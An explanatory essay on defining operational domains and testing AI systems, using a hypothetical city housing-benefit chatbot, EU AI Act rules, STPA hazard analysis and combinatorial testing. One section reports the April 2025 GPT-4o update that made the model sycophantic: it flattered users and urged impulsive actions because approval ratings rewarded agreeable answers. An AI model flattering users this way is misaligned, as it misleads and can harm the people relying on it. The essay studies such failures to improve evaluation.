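ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers the hazards a car can pose even when nothing in it is broken, either because a system isn't good enough for the situation or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The table gives an example of each kind.

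| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | An empty motorway in daylight | Low sun hides a stopped lorry from the camera |
| **Unknown** | An untested mix of rain and roadworks that the car would handle | An untested mix of rain and roadworks in which the car would steer into a barrier |

Developers can deal with the low sun by improving the sensors or by removing that condition from the domain. They first have to discover the problem with rain and roadworks, for example by driving more miles or running simulations. The standard's aim is to make the remaining risk acceptably small, since nobody can show that it is zero.

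Narrowing the domain removes even hazards that nobody has found. A car that never drives itself in snow cannot run into an undiscovered problem with snow, provided it can detect snow. But nobody knows how many hazards remain. If a team finds no new ones for a month, it may have removed nearly all of them, or it may have been looking in the wrong places.

### Does general-purpose AI need a domain?

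A general-purpose language model has no limit on its use comparable to restricting a self-driving car to motorways. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) argued that this makes a proper assessment of the model's risk "intractable". The likelihood and severity of a hazard depend on what people use the system for, and a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to assess them all.

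Khlaaf compares AI evaluation with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements. They neither have nor need a standard assessment that covers every kind of vehicle. AI evaluators should likewise state a domain and assess the risks of each intended use separately.

Khlaaf proposes describing the domain in five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age and race, and the assets at stake. Assessors work through the combinations, write down hazards, and rate each for frequency and severity. They then propose remedies and rate the hazards again. In one example, a skin-cancer classifier whose training data does not properly represent some groups may misclassify a cancer as harmless in a user with darker skin. Khlaaf rates this hazard as critical and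 probable.

Khlaaf's scheme is a sensible way to look for hazards, but it differs somewhat from what a car engineer means by a domain. A car can enter and leave the conditions in its domain, whereas Khlaaf's categories include training data and computing equipment, which are not conditions of use. The scheme also has no equivalent of a car pulling over when it leaves its domain. Taking one main entry from each category gives 108,528 combinations, and fixing the application still leaves 6,384. Khlaaf leaves open how to estimate the likelihood of each hazard, which is needed along with its severity to assess risk.

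Developers could reply that they can measure some hazards, such as garbled Somali, without knowing who will buy the model, because these hazards are common to all uses. Khlaaf answers that the source and consequences of a harm can still differ between applications. This is right about risk, since garbled Somali is a nuisance in a recipe app but could lead to a tenant losing his home if it occurs in the housing chatbot. It supports the conclusion that a complete risk assessment needs a domain, but developers can still assess something useful without one.

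Even with a general-purpose model, each deployer could define a domain for its own application. This is close to what Khlaaf recommends, and there is some evidence that it is practical. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of an assessment process on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. The paper reports early evidence that the process found issues specific to each system. However, both tools had a single purpose. When someone asks a general assistant about recipes, tax and chest pains, there is no organisation in between to define a domain, and the company that sells the assistant has a commercial reason to keep its uses broad.

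### How European law draws the boundary

The EU's AI Act applies both approaches. It regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

For systems, the legal counterpart of a domain is the *intended purpose*. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as the use that the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales materials all help define it. A company that advertises a chatbot for every legal problem therefore can't safely rely on small print that excludes benefit claims.

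*Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems have to evaluate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse, so their responsibility extends somewhat beyond the purpose they have stated. If a chatbot's stated purpose is to explain housing benefit, its provider should expect tenants to ask about eviction.

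The Act divides duties between the *provider*, who develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the *deployer*, who uses it professionally. If the city with the housing chatbot were in the EU and ran it under its own name, the city would probably be both. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers of high-risk systems must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and check that any input data they control suits the intended purpose. If they have reason to think that the system may create a serious risk even when used within the conditions stated in the instructions, they must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities.

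Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its purpose. The Act's list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for benefits. A chatbot that only explains the rules is probably not on that list, but an agent that suspends payments almost certainly is. Anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives the example of an employee who starts screening CVs with a general assistant whose terms forbid it. A lawyer quoted there calls the provisions a potential "massive time bomb", because a company could become a provider without realising it.

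A new provider needs information from the original one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the original provider to share documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Deployers therefore cannot always define their own domains well, because some will lack the information. Companies that supply a general-purpose model for a high-risk system have less room to refuse, since they must agree in writing what information and access they will provide.

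The same amendment postponed most of the high-risk duties. The main dates are now as follows:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| The first eight bans, such as the one on social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
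| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as deciding on benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026, the bans, the duties for general-purpose models and most transparency duties apply, but the deployers' duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Providers and deployers also have to support their staff's understanding of AI. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that national authorities gained their enforcement powers in August. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's timeline, European standards bodies had published only one by October 2026. Public authorities may have until August 2030 for high-risk systems already in use before the new dates, if the systems' design does not change significantly.

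The newest ban takes both purpose and misuse into account. A provider breaks it by supplying a system intended to make the forbidden images, or one that lacks adequate safeguards and can foreseeably and reproducibly make them without significant technical changes. A deployer breaks it only if their own purpose is to make such images. An image generator with poor safeguards could therefore be illegal to sell but legal to use for drawing landscapes.

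### NIST's mapping step

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 includes a similar step, called *Map*, in which an organisation writes down what the system is for, who will use it and where, which laws and social norms apply, and what the system's limits are. The organisation should then know enough to decide whether to go ahead.

Under the AI Act, the provider's statements largely determine a system's intended purpose. NIST encourages organisations to consult people outside the development team, including those whom the system may affect. Tenants' advisers, for example, could point out that people with eviction notices will use a benefits chatbot regardless of its instructions. But an organisation can skip this consultation without breaking any law. The Map step also doesn't specify what a system should do at the boundary of its intended use, though the later *Manage* step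 recommends having a way to switch off a system whose results are inconsistent with that use.

### Why the domain is part of the claim

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the domain, meaning the conditions in which a system was used, is "part of the claim itself" and should not be left to a footnote when results come from real use. Their main example is California's reports on *disengagements*, the occasions when an automated car under test stops driving itself or a human takes over. Companies test on different roads and in different conditions, so their disengagement rates depend on where they drove as well as how well the cars drove. The state's motor vehicle department says the reports are not meant for comparing companies.

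The following invented figures show how misleading such a comparison can be:

| | Motorway miles | Disengagements | City miles | Disengagements | Total per 100,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 90,000 | 9 | 10,000 | 20 | 29 |
| Company B | 20,000 | 1 | 80,000 | 80 | 81 |

Company B's cars disengage half as often as Company A's on each kind of road, but its overall rate is nearly three times as high because it does most of its testing in cities. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Someone who ranked the companies by the last column would choose the worse car for both kinds of road.

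Federal crash reports also count crashes without recording how far the cars drove, and several reports may describe the same crash. Lin and colleagues consider a study of 7.14 million miles by Waymo's driverless cars stronger evidence, because it compared crashes per mile with benchmarks for human drivers. But the study's conclusions apply only to similar places and conditions, and severe crashes are so rare that comparing them reliably takes far more miles.

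To prevent such mistakes, Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract". Before interpreting any data, evaluators would state which ability they want to measure, how many opportunities for failure there were, which domain the claim covers, how events entered the records, and who controlled the data. Nobody has tested the proposal yet, as they acknowledge, but the city could use it straight away. If the contractor reports only three complaints in a neighbouring city, officials should ask how many conversations took place, in which languages, and whether residents knew how to complain.

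A stated domain can mislead too, if it leaves out the difficult cases. For a domain $D$, the failure rate in use and the share of conversations covered are

$$F(D) = \frac{\sum_{x \in D} p(x) f(x)}{\sum_{x \in D} p(x)}, \qquad P(D) = \sum_{x \in D} p(x)$$

In the earlier example of 100,000 conversations a year, calm English speakers who left out one fact about a change in circumstances accounted for 2,000 of the 2,541 failures. If the contractor excludes this group from the domain, $F(D)$ falls from 2.5% to 0.6% without any improvement to the chatbot. But $P(D)$ also falls, to 90%, and the other 10,000 conversations still take place. The city should therefore ask for both numbers, and for a description of what happens to everyone outside the domain.

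### A domain for the housing chatbot

A domain for the chatbot could look like this:

| Condition | Inside the domain | How the system checks |
|---|---|---|
| Language | English or Polish | Language detector on each message |
| Request | Qualifying, papers to send, changes in circumstances | Opening question and a classifier |
| Household | One adult, a couple, or a family with children | Checklist before any advice |
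| Facts | Complete | The same checklist |
| Distress | Calm, worried or angry, but not in crisis | Classifier, and a button to reach an officer |
| Length | Up to 20 messages from the resident | Counter |
| Documents | Current rules only | Date on each retrieved page |
| Actions | Answer questions and pass cases to staff | Fixed permissions |
| Staff | Check at least a weekly sample; open referrals within one working day | Office records |

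The domain doesn't limit residents' knowledge of the rules, because the chatbot can't reliably tell who is confident but wrong. The checklist asks for missing facts, so the city doesn't have to turn away everyone whose first message is incomplete. Fixed permissions matter because an agent whose tools change can leave its domain even if its users and tasks stay the same.

This domain contains 1,944 of the 1,048,576 test points defined by the ten parameters in the previous section, or about 0.2%. It could still cover most conversations, because much of the reduction comes from conditions that the city controls, such as whether its documents are up to date.

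Suppose a worried resident asks in English which papers prove a drop in income. She answers the checklist, and the conversation stays inside the domain until her fourth message, when she adds, "They want me out by Friday." This is a threatened eviction, which puts the conversation just outside the domain. A rule that looks for the word "eviction" would miss it.

The chatbot could instead start every conversation by asking whether anyone has told the resident to leave their home or given them a court date. A separate classifier could check each new message for signs of either. When the opening question or the classifier finds a problem, the chatbot should stop giving benefit advice, explain why, send the conversation to an officer and confirm that it has arrived. A car that has stopped at the roadside is usually fairly safe, but a tenant whose chatbot stops at midnight may have a hearing in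 the morning, so the city also needs an out-of-hours phone number that someone answers.

False alarms from the classifier add to the officers' workload. Suppose that 500 of the 100,000 conversations a year involve a threatened eviction, and the classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The officers would receive 450 genuine cases and 1,990 false alarms a year, or about 47 referrals a week, which six people could probably manage. If the classifier wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, they would receive about 200 referrals a week, and the urgent cases might wait too long.

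The classifier would still miss 50 tenants. The opening question is likely to miss some of the same people, because someone who is too frightened or ashamed to answer it may also write vague messages. So even if the question catches 80% of all tenants facing eviction, it may catch a smaller share of those 50, leaving more than ten who get past both checks. The city should test both checks on the same conversations and count how many tenants get past both.

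## Listing the parameters and knowing what is missing

The city can limit its chatbot to certain languages, requests and documents only because someone listed those conditions. The ten parameters and the domain based on them leave out the number of days before a resident's hearing. That number matters because a promise to open referrals within one working day doesn't help someone whose hearing is tomorrow morning. Testers can find some omissions like this by questioning people who know the work or by reasoning backwards from possible harm. They may find others only by reading records of what has already happened.

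### Asking people who know the work

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes *context specification*, a procedure for turning people's concerns into things an evaluator can measure. It starts with interviews, workshops, company documents and logs. Evaluators sort what they learn into named *constructs*, such as productivity or over-reliance. They then work out how the system could affect each one and what an observer would see if it did. They record the results in a *Context Brief*, which also lists open questions and whether a computer test could answer them or someone has to watch the system in use.

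One example is a hypothetical rail operator with 1,000 employees that wants software to rank job applicants and a chatbot to answer recruiters' questions about them. One concern is that staff will rely on the tool too much. The brief suggests this could happen because recruiters have many applications and little time, so they trust whoever is at the top of the list. To find out whether this happens, evaluators would need to know how often recruiters override the ranking and whether they read the chatbot's summary before the application itself.

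Testers would not discover that reading order matters by examining the model, but they can easily vary it. The housing office could run the same comparison with some officers reading the chatbot's summary of a case before the resident's own words and others reading it after.

Interviews reveal only what participants know and are willing to say. Holmes and colleagues warn that office politics can limit what people disclose, and that company records are often incomplete or out of date. They suggest having a language model search the documents first, but they expect to need people for unwritten facts such as informal workarounds. The rail operator is hypothetical, so the example shows what a brief looks like but doesn't test whether the procedure finds faults that a quicker one would miss.

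Choong and colleagues used a worksheet and interviews with 17 financial experts to produce 107 test scenarios. The experts supplied six uses of AI, such as drafting credit memos and reporting suspicious transactions. From these, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 first wrote titles and one-sentence descriptions for the scenarios. It then added users, benefits, risks and measures of success, and finally a story and an objective for the tester. Researchers reviewed the output after each step, so they could catch an unrealistic title before the model built a whole scenario on it.

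This adds variety within the six uses, with about 18 scenarios for each, but it can't add a seventh use. All six were internal to the companies. Choong and colleagues suggest that the experts may have hesitated to discuss uses that involve customers, or that their industry avoids such uses as too risky. A bank that ran all 107 scenarios would probably never test what happens when a customer talks to the AI directly. The researchers have a checklist for deciding whether a scenario is ready to use, but they have not yet tested it with experts.

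### Working backwards from harm

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method based on Leveson's view that accidents can arise from interactions between parts that work correctly. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides it into four steps, which the city could apply to the chatbot.

The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. One loss is that a resident loses their home, and a corresponding hazard is that a resident with an urgent case gets no help before the deadline. The handbook advises against naming a component at this stage. If the analysts wrote "the chatbot fails to send the message", they might never look at what happens in the mailbox.

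Next, they draw a diagram of who or what controls what. Managers set the officers' procedures, officers decide what to do about each case, and the chatbot advises residents and passes cases to officers. The diagram also includes the information that comes back, such as confirmation that a case has arrived. If nothing sends the chatbot that confirmation, the diagram will show the gap.

In the third step, the analysts consider four ways each *control action* could be unsafe. A control action is a decision or command that one part of the system uses to direct another. The table lists the four ways for one control action, passing a case to an officer.

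| How the action is unsafe | Example | Condition to vary in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Not taken | A resident writes "they want me out by Friday", and the chatbot keeps explaining the benefit rules | How the resident describes the threat |
| Taken when it causes a hazard | The chatbot passes on routine questions while urgent cases are waiting | Number of cases in the queue |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The chatbot passes on a case on Friday evening, before a hearing on Monday morning | Time of the referral; days until the hearing |
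| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The chatbot closes the conversation before an officer replies | Time until an officer replies |

The handbook applies the fourth category only to actions that last for some time, so in the bottom row a handover counts as continuing until an officer replies.

STPA helps find parameters because analysts have to state the context in which each action is unsafe. Leveson and Thomas point out that engineers would never include an action that was always unsafe. The last column contains several conditions missing from the original ten parameters, including the queue and the time left before the hearing.

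Finally, the analysts ask why each unsafe action might occur, and why a correct action might have no effect. For example, the chatbot may not recognise the resident's phrase as a threat of eviction, or it may send the case promptly to a mailbox that nobody opens until Monday. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure for these explanations, partly so that reviewers can check for gaps.

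*Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* shows how to turn such conditions into a parameter space. Its example is a controller for train doors. The train's position, its motion, any emergency and any obstruction have three possible values each, and the door's position has four, which gives 324 contexts in which the controller might open the doors. Every parameter includes the value "unknown", because the controller has to do something even when it lacks information. The chatbot's handover needs this value too, because "I have passed your case to an officer" is the right message if the case has arrived, but not if the handover has failed or its status is unknown.

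Safeguards are also worth analysing. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) gives the example of an output check that suppresses correct answers. The chatbot's privacy filter could similarly delete a landlord's name that the officer needs.

Leveson and Thomas report that, in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They developed STPA, so this is not independent evidence, and such comparisons can't count the causes that every method missed. STPA can also produce a lot of paperwork. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a system with only five components and 20 control actions could have 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios leading to a loss. Language models can help write these, but using them creates other hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026)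 applies STPA to such a tool and identifies several, including unlogged model calls and a tampered system description that steers the analysis.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried STPA on three AI systems, including one that warns doctors about sepsis in premature babies. They found that retraining or new uses can outpace a system's safeguards, a source of harm that traditional STPA doesn't usually consider. The results depend on what the analyst chooses to include, so Rismani and colleagues recommend that several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their lists.

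### Reading the records

Usage logs contain requests that a workshop would not have suggested. A reviewer might find that some residents paste in whole letters from their landlords, or that a daughter is writing on behalf of her father. The daughter's case suggests adding a parameter for who is typing, because she may not know her father's income. If the system is an agent that chooses its own searches, logs may also be the only way to learn some of its inputs.

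Someone who gives up at the opening screen leaves no message in the logs. Logs can also make a failure look like a success, for example when a resident thanks the chatbot for a wrong answer and leaves.

Incident reports start from harm, so they can show which conditions combined to cause it, but they depend on someone noticing the harm. If the chatbot wrongly tells a family that they don't qualify, they may never apply, and nobody will report an incident. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) includes shared incident reporting among its priorities, along with fast, broad screening for unknown risks before release.

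An incident also doesn't determine how broadly to describe its cause. In the driving example from Chang and colleagues, a value of "fire engine", or even "emergency vehicle", would have left out the school bus.

### How values can hide failures

Even when testers have the right parameter, they can choose values that conceal a problem. Suppose they divide language into "English" and "other language". In a year, the second group contains 900 conversations in Polish, of which 1% fail, and 100 in Somali, of which 40% fail. In total, 49 of the 1,000 conversations fail, or 4.9%, just within the city's limit of 5%. The testers would report that the chatbot works acceptably in other languages, despite the high failure rate in Somali.

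A small test might not include any conversations in Somali. If the testers draw 20 conversations at random from this group, there is a 12% chance that all 20 will be in Polish.

Numerical ranges cause the same difficulty. If the system starts to lose early messages after the fifteenth, a test with eight messages will not reveal the fault, although eight and sixteen both count as the value "6 to 20". Software testers therefore often choose numbers just below and just above a known limit.

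Splitting every value in two would give each of the ten parameters eight values instead of four, and the space would grow from about a million test points to about a billion. It makes more sense to split a value only when there is a reason to expect different failure rates within it, and to read the failures in each broad group to see whether they have something in common.

### Who decides what counts

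In STPA, a loss is anything that stakeholders find unacceptable, so the result depends on which stakeholders the analysts consult. Holmes and colleagues list job applicants among the people the rail operator's software would affect, but the interviews in their example are with human resources staff, hiring managers and senior leaders. Recruiters will probably mention time pressure, but are less likely to mention an applicant who spent two years caring for a parent and has no chance to explain the gap before the software ranks her.

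Experts can anticipate some of what people who weren't consulted would say. In Rismani and colleagues' work on an automated insulin system, the lead author met monthly with two machine-learning researchers, and the list of losses included patients' comfort and autonomy. But a patient could have told them which discomforts would make someone switch the system off.

For the housing chatbot, a refuge worker might point out that some residents share a phone with an abusive partner who reads their messages. Whether someone else can read the conversation would then become a parameter, because it affects what the chatbot can safely write and whether it should send a reminder. If nobody raises the issue, the parameter will be left out and never tested, and the reported failure rate will not show the omission.

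Rismani and colleagues argue that writing down the losses at the start makes omissions visible and open to challenge. This is true only if the people who would object can see the list. The city could publish it and pay tenants' groups to review it before testing begins, when it is still easy to add a parameter.

### A problem that OpenAI knew about but did not test

A company can also know about a problem and still leave it out of its tests. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or inclined to please the user. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI gives its account of how the update got through its checks.

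Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's personality, general usefulness, and skills such as maths and coding. Its safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, though they also included questions about suicide and health. Experts tried the model by hand. OpenAI then gave it to a small number of users in an *A/B test*, which compares two versions in real use, and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers they preferred and how they used the product.

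The automated tests generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model, but some of the experts said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users and released it, which it later called the wrong decision. None of the release tests tracked sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while and company researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

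In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) call risks like this one "unknown knowns", which result from blind spots in the assessment method. They recommend working systematically through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can do in its surroundings and the areas of life it could affect. That may help a company list a risk, but someone still has to design a test for it.

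The A/B test was poorly suited to this problem. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, so a model that learned to win approval through flattery would also tend to do well when users rated it in the test. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem, it also admits that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

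Sycophancy is a kind of failure, not a condition of use. The conditions that needed more attention were what people wanted from ChatGPT and how long they had been using it. OpenAI says people had started asking for deeply personal advice much more often than a year earlier. A tester needs to list both conditions and failures, because a scorer who checks only the facts will miss flattery even when the test includes a user who wants approval for a reckless decision.

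OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before releases and block a launch over concerns about behaviour even when the measurements look good. It initially said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem.

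### Estimating what is missing

Nobody can list the cases they have failed to think of, but it is possible to estimate how often such cases will turn up. The statistician I. J. Good published a method in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, with whom he had worked on codebreaking during the war. If $N$ is the number of cases in a random sample and $N_1$ is the number of kinds that appear in it exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is

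$$P(\text{the next case is of an unseen kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

To see why, take one case out of the sample at random. Its kind is absent from the remaining cases only if it appeared exactly once, and the chance of picking such a case is $N_1/N$. More formally, let $q_i$ be the share of all cases that are of kind $i$. The average value of $N_1/N$ is then

$$\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^{N-1}$$

This is also the exact chance that a case is of a new kind after someone has seen $N-1$ others. For a large sample, one case more or less makes little difference to that chance.

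Suppose the city draws 500 conversations at random and sorts them by the resident's situation. It finds 60 kinds, of which 20 appear once and ten appear twice. The estimated share of conversations involving situations not on the city's list is $20/500$, or 4%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. That is about 4,000 of the chatbot's 100,000 conversations a year.

The estimate doesn't indicate how many kinds are missing, whether the chatbot would fail on them or how much harm would follow. It also depends on how finely the reviewers sort. If they treat every household as unique, each of the 500 conversations counts as its own kind and the estimate is 100%. The city should settle the sorting rules first and have two people apply them to some of the same conversations.

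The sample also has to be random and resemble future use. Incident reports would at best support an estimate for the next *report*, because people don't report every kind of failure equally often. The method also doesn't help with differences that reviewers don't recognise. If OpenAI's reviewers had sorted conversations by topic alone, a flattering answer about a career change would have gone under "careers", and $N_1$ would not have reflected the problem.

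### Repairing failures singly or in groups

Some of the missing cases will come to light only when the system fails. Chang and colleagues, who propose locating each error in a space of conditions, prove two theorems about how long it takes to repair everything. Their paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, considers a system that fails in $M$ scenarios. In each round, one of the scenarios turns up at random. If it is still unrepaired, the developer tries to repair it and succeeds with probability $p_R$. The average number of rounds needed to repair all of them is

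$$E[T_{\text{single}}] = \frac{M}{p_R}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{M}\right)$$

When $s$ scenarios remain, the next round repairs one with probability $sp_R/M$, so the average wait is $M/(sp_R)$ rounds. Adding these waits for every $s$ from $M$ down to 1 proves the formula.

Now suppose that the scenarios belong to $K$ groups of equal size, and that the developer tries to repair the whole group whenever one of its members turns up. If this succeeds with probability $p_P$, the same reasoning gives

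$$E[T_{\text{group}}] = \frac{K}{p_P}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

Repairing 1,000 scenarios one at a time takes about 8,320 rounds if each repair has a 0.9 chance of success. Repairing them in 50 groups takes about 750 rounds, even if the chance of success is only 0.3. Grouping would still be faster if that chance were as low as 0.03. Single repairs are slow mainly because the last few scenarios take so long to appear. The final ten take about 3,250 rounds, or 39% of the total.

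These results assume that all scenarios are equally frequent, which is rarely true. If one scenario turns up once in a million rounds, a developer who makes single repairs will wait about 1.1 million rounds on average to repair it. If that scenario shares a group with one that turns up every 100 rounds, a developer who repairs whole groups will repair both within about 330 rounds on average, probably without ever seeing the rare one. But if the rare scenarios form a group of their own, the wait may still be very long.

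The developer also has to know the groups. If every scenario turns out to need its own repair, there are 1,000 groups, and with a success chance of 0.3 the work takes about 25,000 rounds, three times as long as single repairs. Chang and colleagues write that even in this extreme case the backlog of known but unrepaired errors is no worse than with single repairs. But when group repairs are less likely to succeed, their own formulas give a backlog after 1,000 rounds of about 373 errors with grouping and 39 without. A group with one member should be as easy to repair as the member itself, so the real penalty would probably be smaller.

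A more likely mistake is to group scenarios that have different causes. The contractor might group all the missed evictions and teach the chatbot more English phrases for being told to leave. That would not help residents who write in Somali, but the contractor would record the whole group as repaired. To catch this, the city could keep some examples from each group away from the contractor and use them to check the repair.

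The theorems also assume that repairs never undo earlier ones and that the list of scenarios is finite. The first assumption is doubtful for language models, because retraining can damage existing abilities. The second is doubtful for a benefits office, where a new housing law can add scenarios faster than the contractor fixes failures in the old ones.

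## Testing combinations of conditions

Even with a complete list of parameters, the city would have too many combinations to try. The housing chatbot's ten parameters give about a million test points, which would take about two years to test at one a minute, around the clock. Software engineers reduce the work by letting one value stand for many similar ones, and by testing combinations within small groups of conditions instead of across all ten.

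### Letting one value stand for many

An *equivalence class* is a set of values that a tester expects the system to handle in the same way. Suppose residents with more than £16,000 in savings don't qualify for housing benefit. The tester could divide savings into two classes, up to £16,000 and above it, and try one amount from each. But if a programmer wrote "£16,000 or more" by mistake, the fault would appear only at exactly £16,000. Testers therefore also try *boundary values*, here £15,999, £16,000 and £16,001.

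Testing one value from each class assumes that if the software works correctly for that value, it works correctly for the others, as Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) explain in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*. In a benefit calculator, a programmer can check this by reading the line of code that compares savings with the limit, but nobody can find such a line in a language model. The chatbot might handle "£17,000" correctly but not "about 15 grand, plus what my mum left me". Classes such as "one important fact missing" also cover thousands of possible messages, so the assumption is much riskier for the chatbot.

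### Covering every pair

A set of tests has *t-way coverage* if every permitted combination of values of any $t$ parameters appears in at least one test. Two-way coverage, or *pairwise* coverage, means that every pair of values appears somewhere. Testers call a table of tests with this property a *covering array*. Here is one for four of the chatbot's parameters, with three values each:

| Test | Language | Documents | Facts given | Request |
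|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | current | complete | whether they qualify |
| 2 | English | out of date | one missing | threatened eviction |
| 3 | English | nothing found | most missing | change in circumstances |
| 4 | Polish | current | one missing | change in circumstances |
| 5 | Polish | out of date | most missing | whether they qualify |
| 6 | Polish | nothing found | complete | threatened eviction |
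| 7 | Somali | current | most missing | threatened eviction |
| 8 | Somali | out of date | complete | change in circumstances |
| 9 | Somali | nothing found | one missing | whether they qualify |

In any two columns, all nine possible pairs of values appear, so these nine tests cover every pair. Trying every combination would take 81 tests. Each test covers six of the 54 pairs, so no smaller set could cover them all.

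The table covers only a third of the combinations of three values. For example, no test combines a Somali speaker, an eviction case and outdated documents, so the tests could miss a fault that occurs only when all three conditions are present.

The ten parameters in the chatbot's full space can be paired in 45 ways, and each pairing has 16 pairs of values, which makes 720 pairs of values in total. A single test covers 45 of them, so the city needs at least 16 tests to cover every pair. Each test also covers 120 of the 7,680 triples, so covering every triple takes at least 64 tests.

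Real covering arrays are larger than these minimums, because some repetition is unavoidable. With four values each, 16 tests can cover every pair for up to five parameters but not for ten. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide published by NIST, report the sizes that their free software produced:

| | All pairs | All triples | All combinations of four |
|---|---|---|---|
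| Minimum by simple counting | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| 10 parameters, 4 values each | 30 | 151 | 657 |
| 20 parameters, 4 values each | 37 | 209 | 1,126 |

The city could instead choose tests at random. Each random test has a 1 in 64 chance of including a given triple, so the city would need about 191 tests for a 95% chance of trying that triple at least once. In the guide's comparison, 151 random tests covered about 90% of all triples, so the covering array's advantage is mostly in covering the remaining 10%. Covering every triple at random took 914 tests. By calculation, about 600 would be more typical, which is still four times as many as the covering array requires.

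### Why the numbers grow as they do

Doubling the number of parameters from ten to twenty raises the number of test points from a million to a trillion, but the tests needed to cover all triples rise only from 151 to 209. A short argument with random tests explains why. Suppose there are $k$ parameters with $v$ values each. A random test misses a given combination of $t$ values with probability $1 - 1/v^t$, so after $N$ random tests the average number of combinations still missing is

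$$\binom{k}{t}\, v^t \left(1 - \frac{1}{v^t}\right)^{N}$$

The first two factors count the combinations. If the average number of missed combinations is below 1, at least one set of $N$ tests must miss none, because the number missed is always a whole number. For the chatbot's triples, the average falls below 1 at 569 tests. Good algorithms find much smaller sets, but the formula shows how the number of tests grows.

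Each new test covers, on average, 1/64 of the triples still missing. Twenty parameters give 9.5 times as many triples as ten, but because each test covers the same average fraction of what remains, 712 tests are enough. If the city instead wants every combination of four values across the original ten parameters, each test covers only 1/256 of what is missing, and the city needs about 2,780 tests. In general, the number of tests grows in proportion to $v^t \log k$. Adding a parameter therefore requires few extra tests, while raising $t$ by one multiplies the number of tests by roughly the number of values.

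A city that is unsure whether to include the number of days before a resident's hearing can add that parameter with only a few more tests. Splitting every value in two, however, would multiply the number of tests needed to cover triples by about eight.

### How many conditions does a failure need?

Pairwise testing makes sense only if most failures require no more than two particular conditions. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo count the conditions needed to trigger a failure. If a microwave oven fails only when someone sets the power to "High" and the time to 20 minutes, the number is two.

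Researchers analysed 329 error reports from a large system that NASA was building to manage scientific data. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, 2008) reports that, in this data, one condition was enough to trigger 67% of the failures, 93% needed at most two, and 98% needed at most three. Earlier studies had found a similar pattern. Among 109 recalls of medical devices with faulty software, testing every pair of conditions would have exposed 97% of the flaws, and the most complicated flaw needed four conditions to trigger it. In a web browser and a web server, more than 70% of failures needed one or two conditions and none needed more than six.

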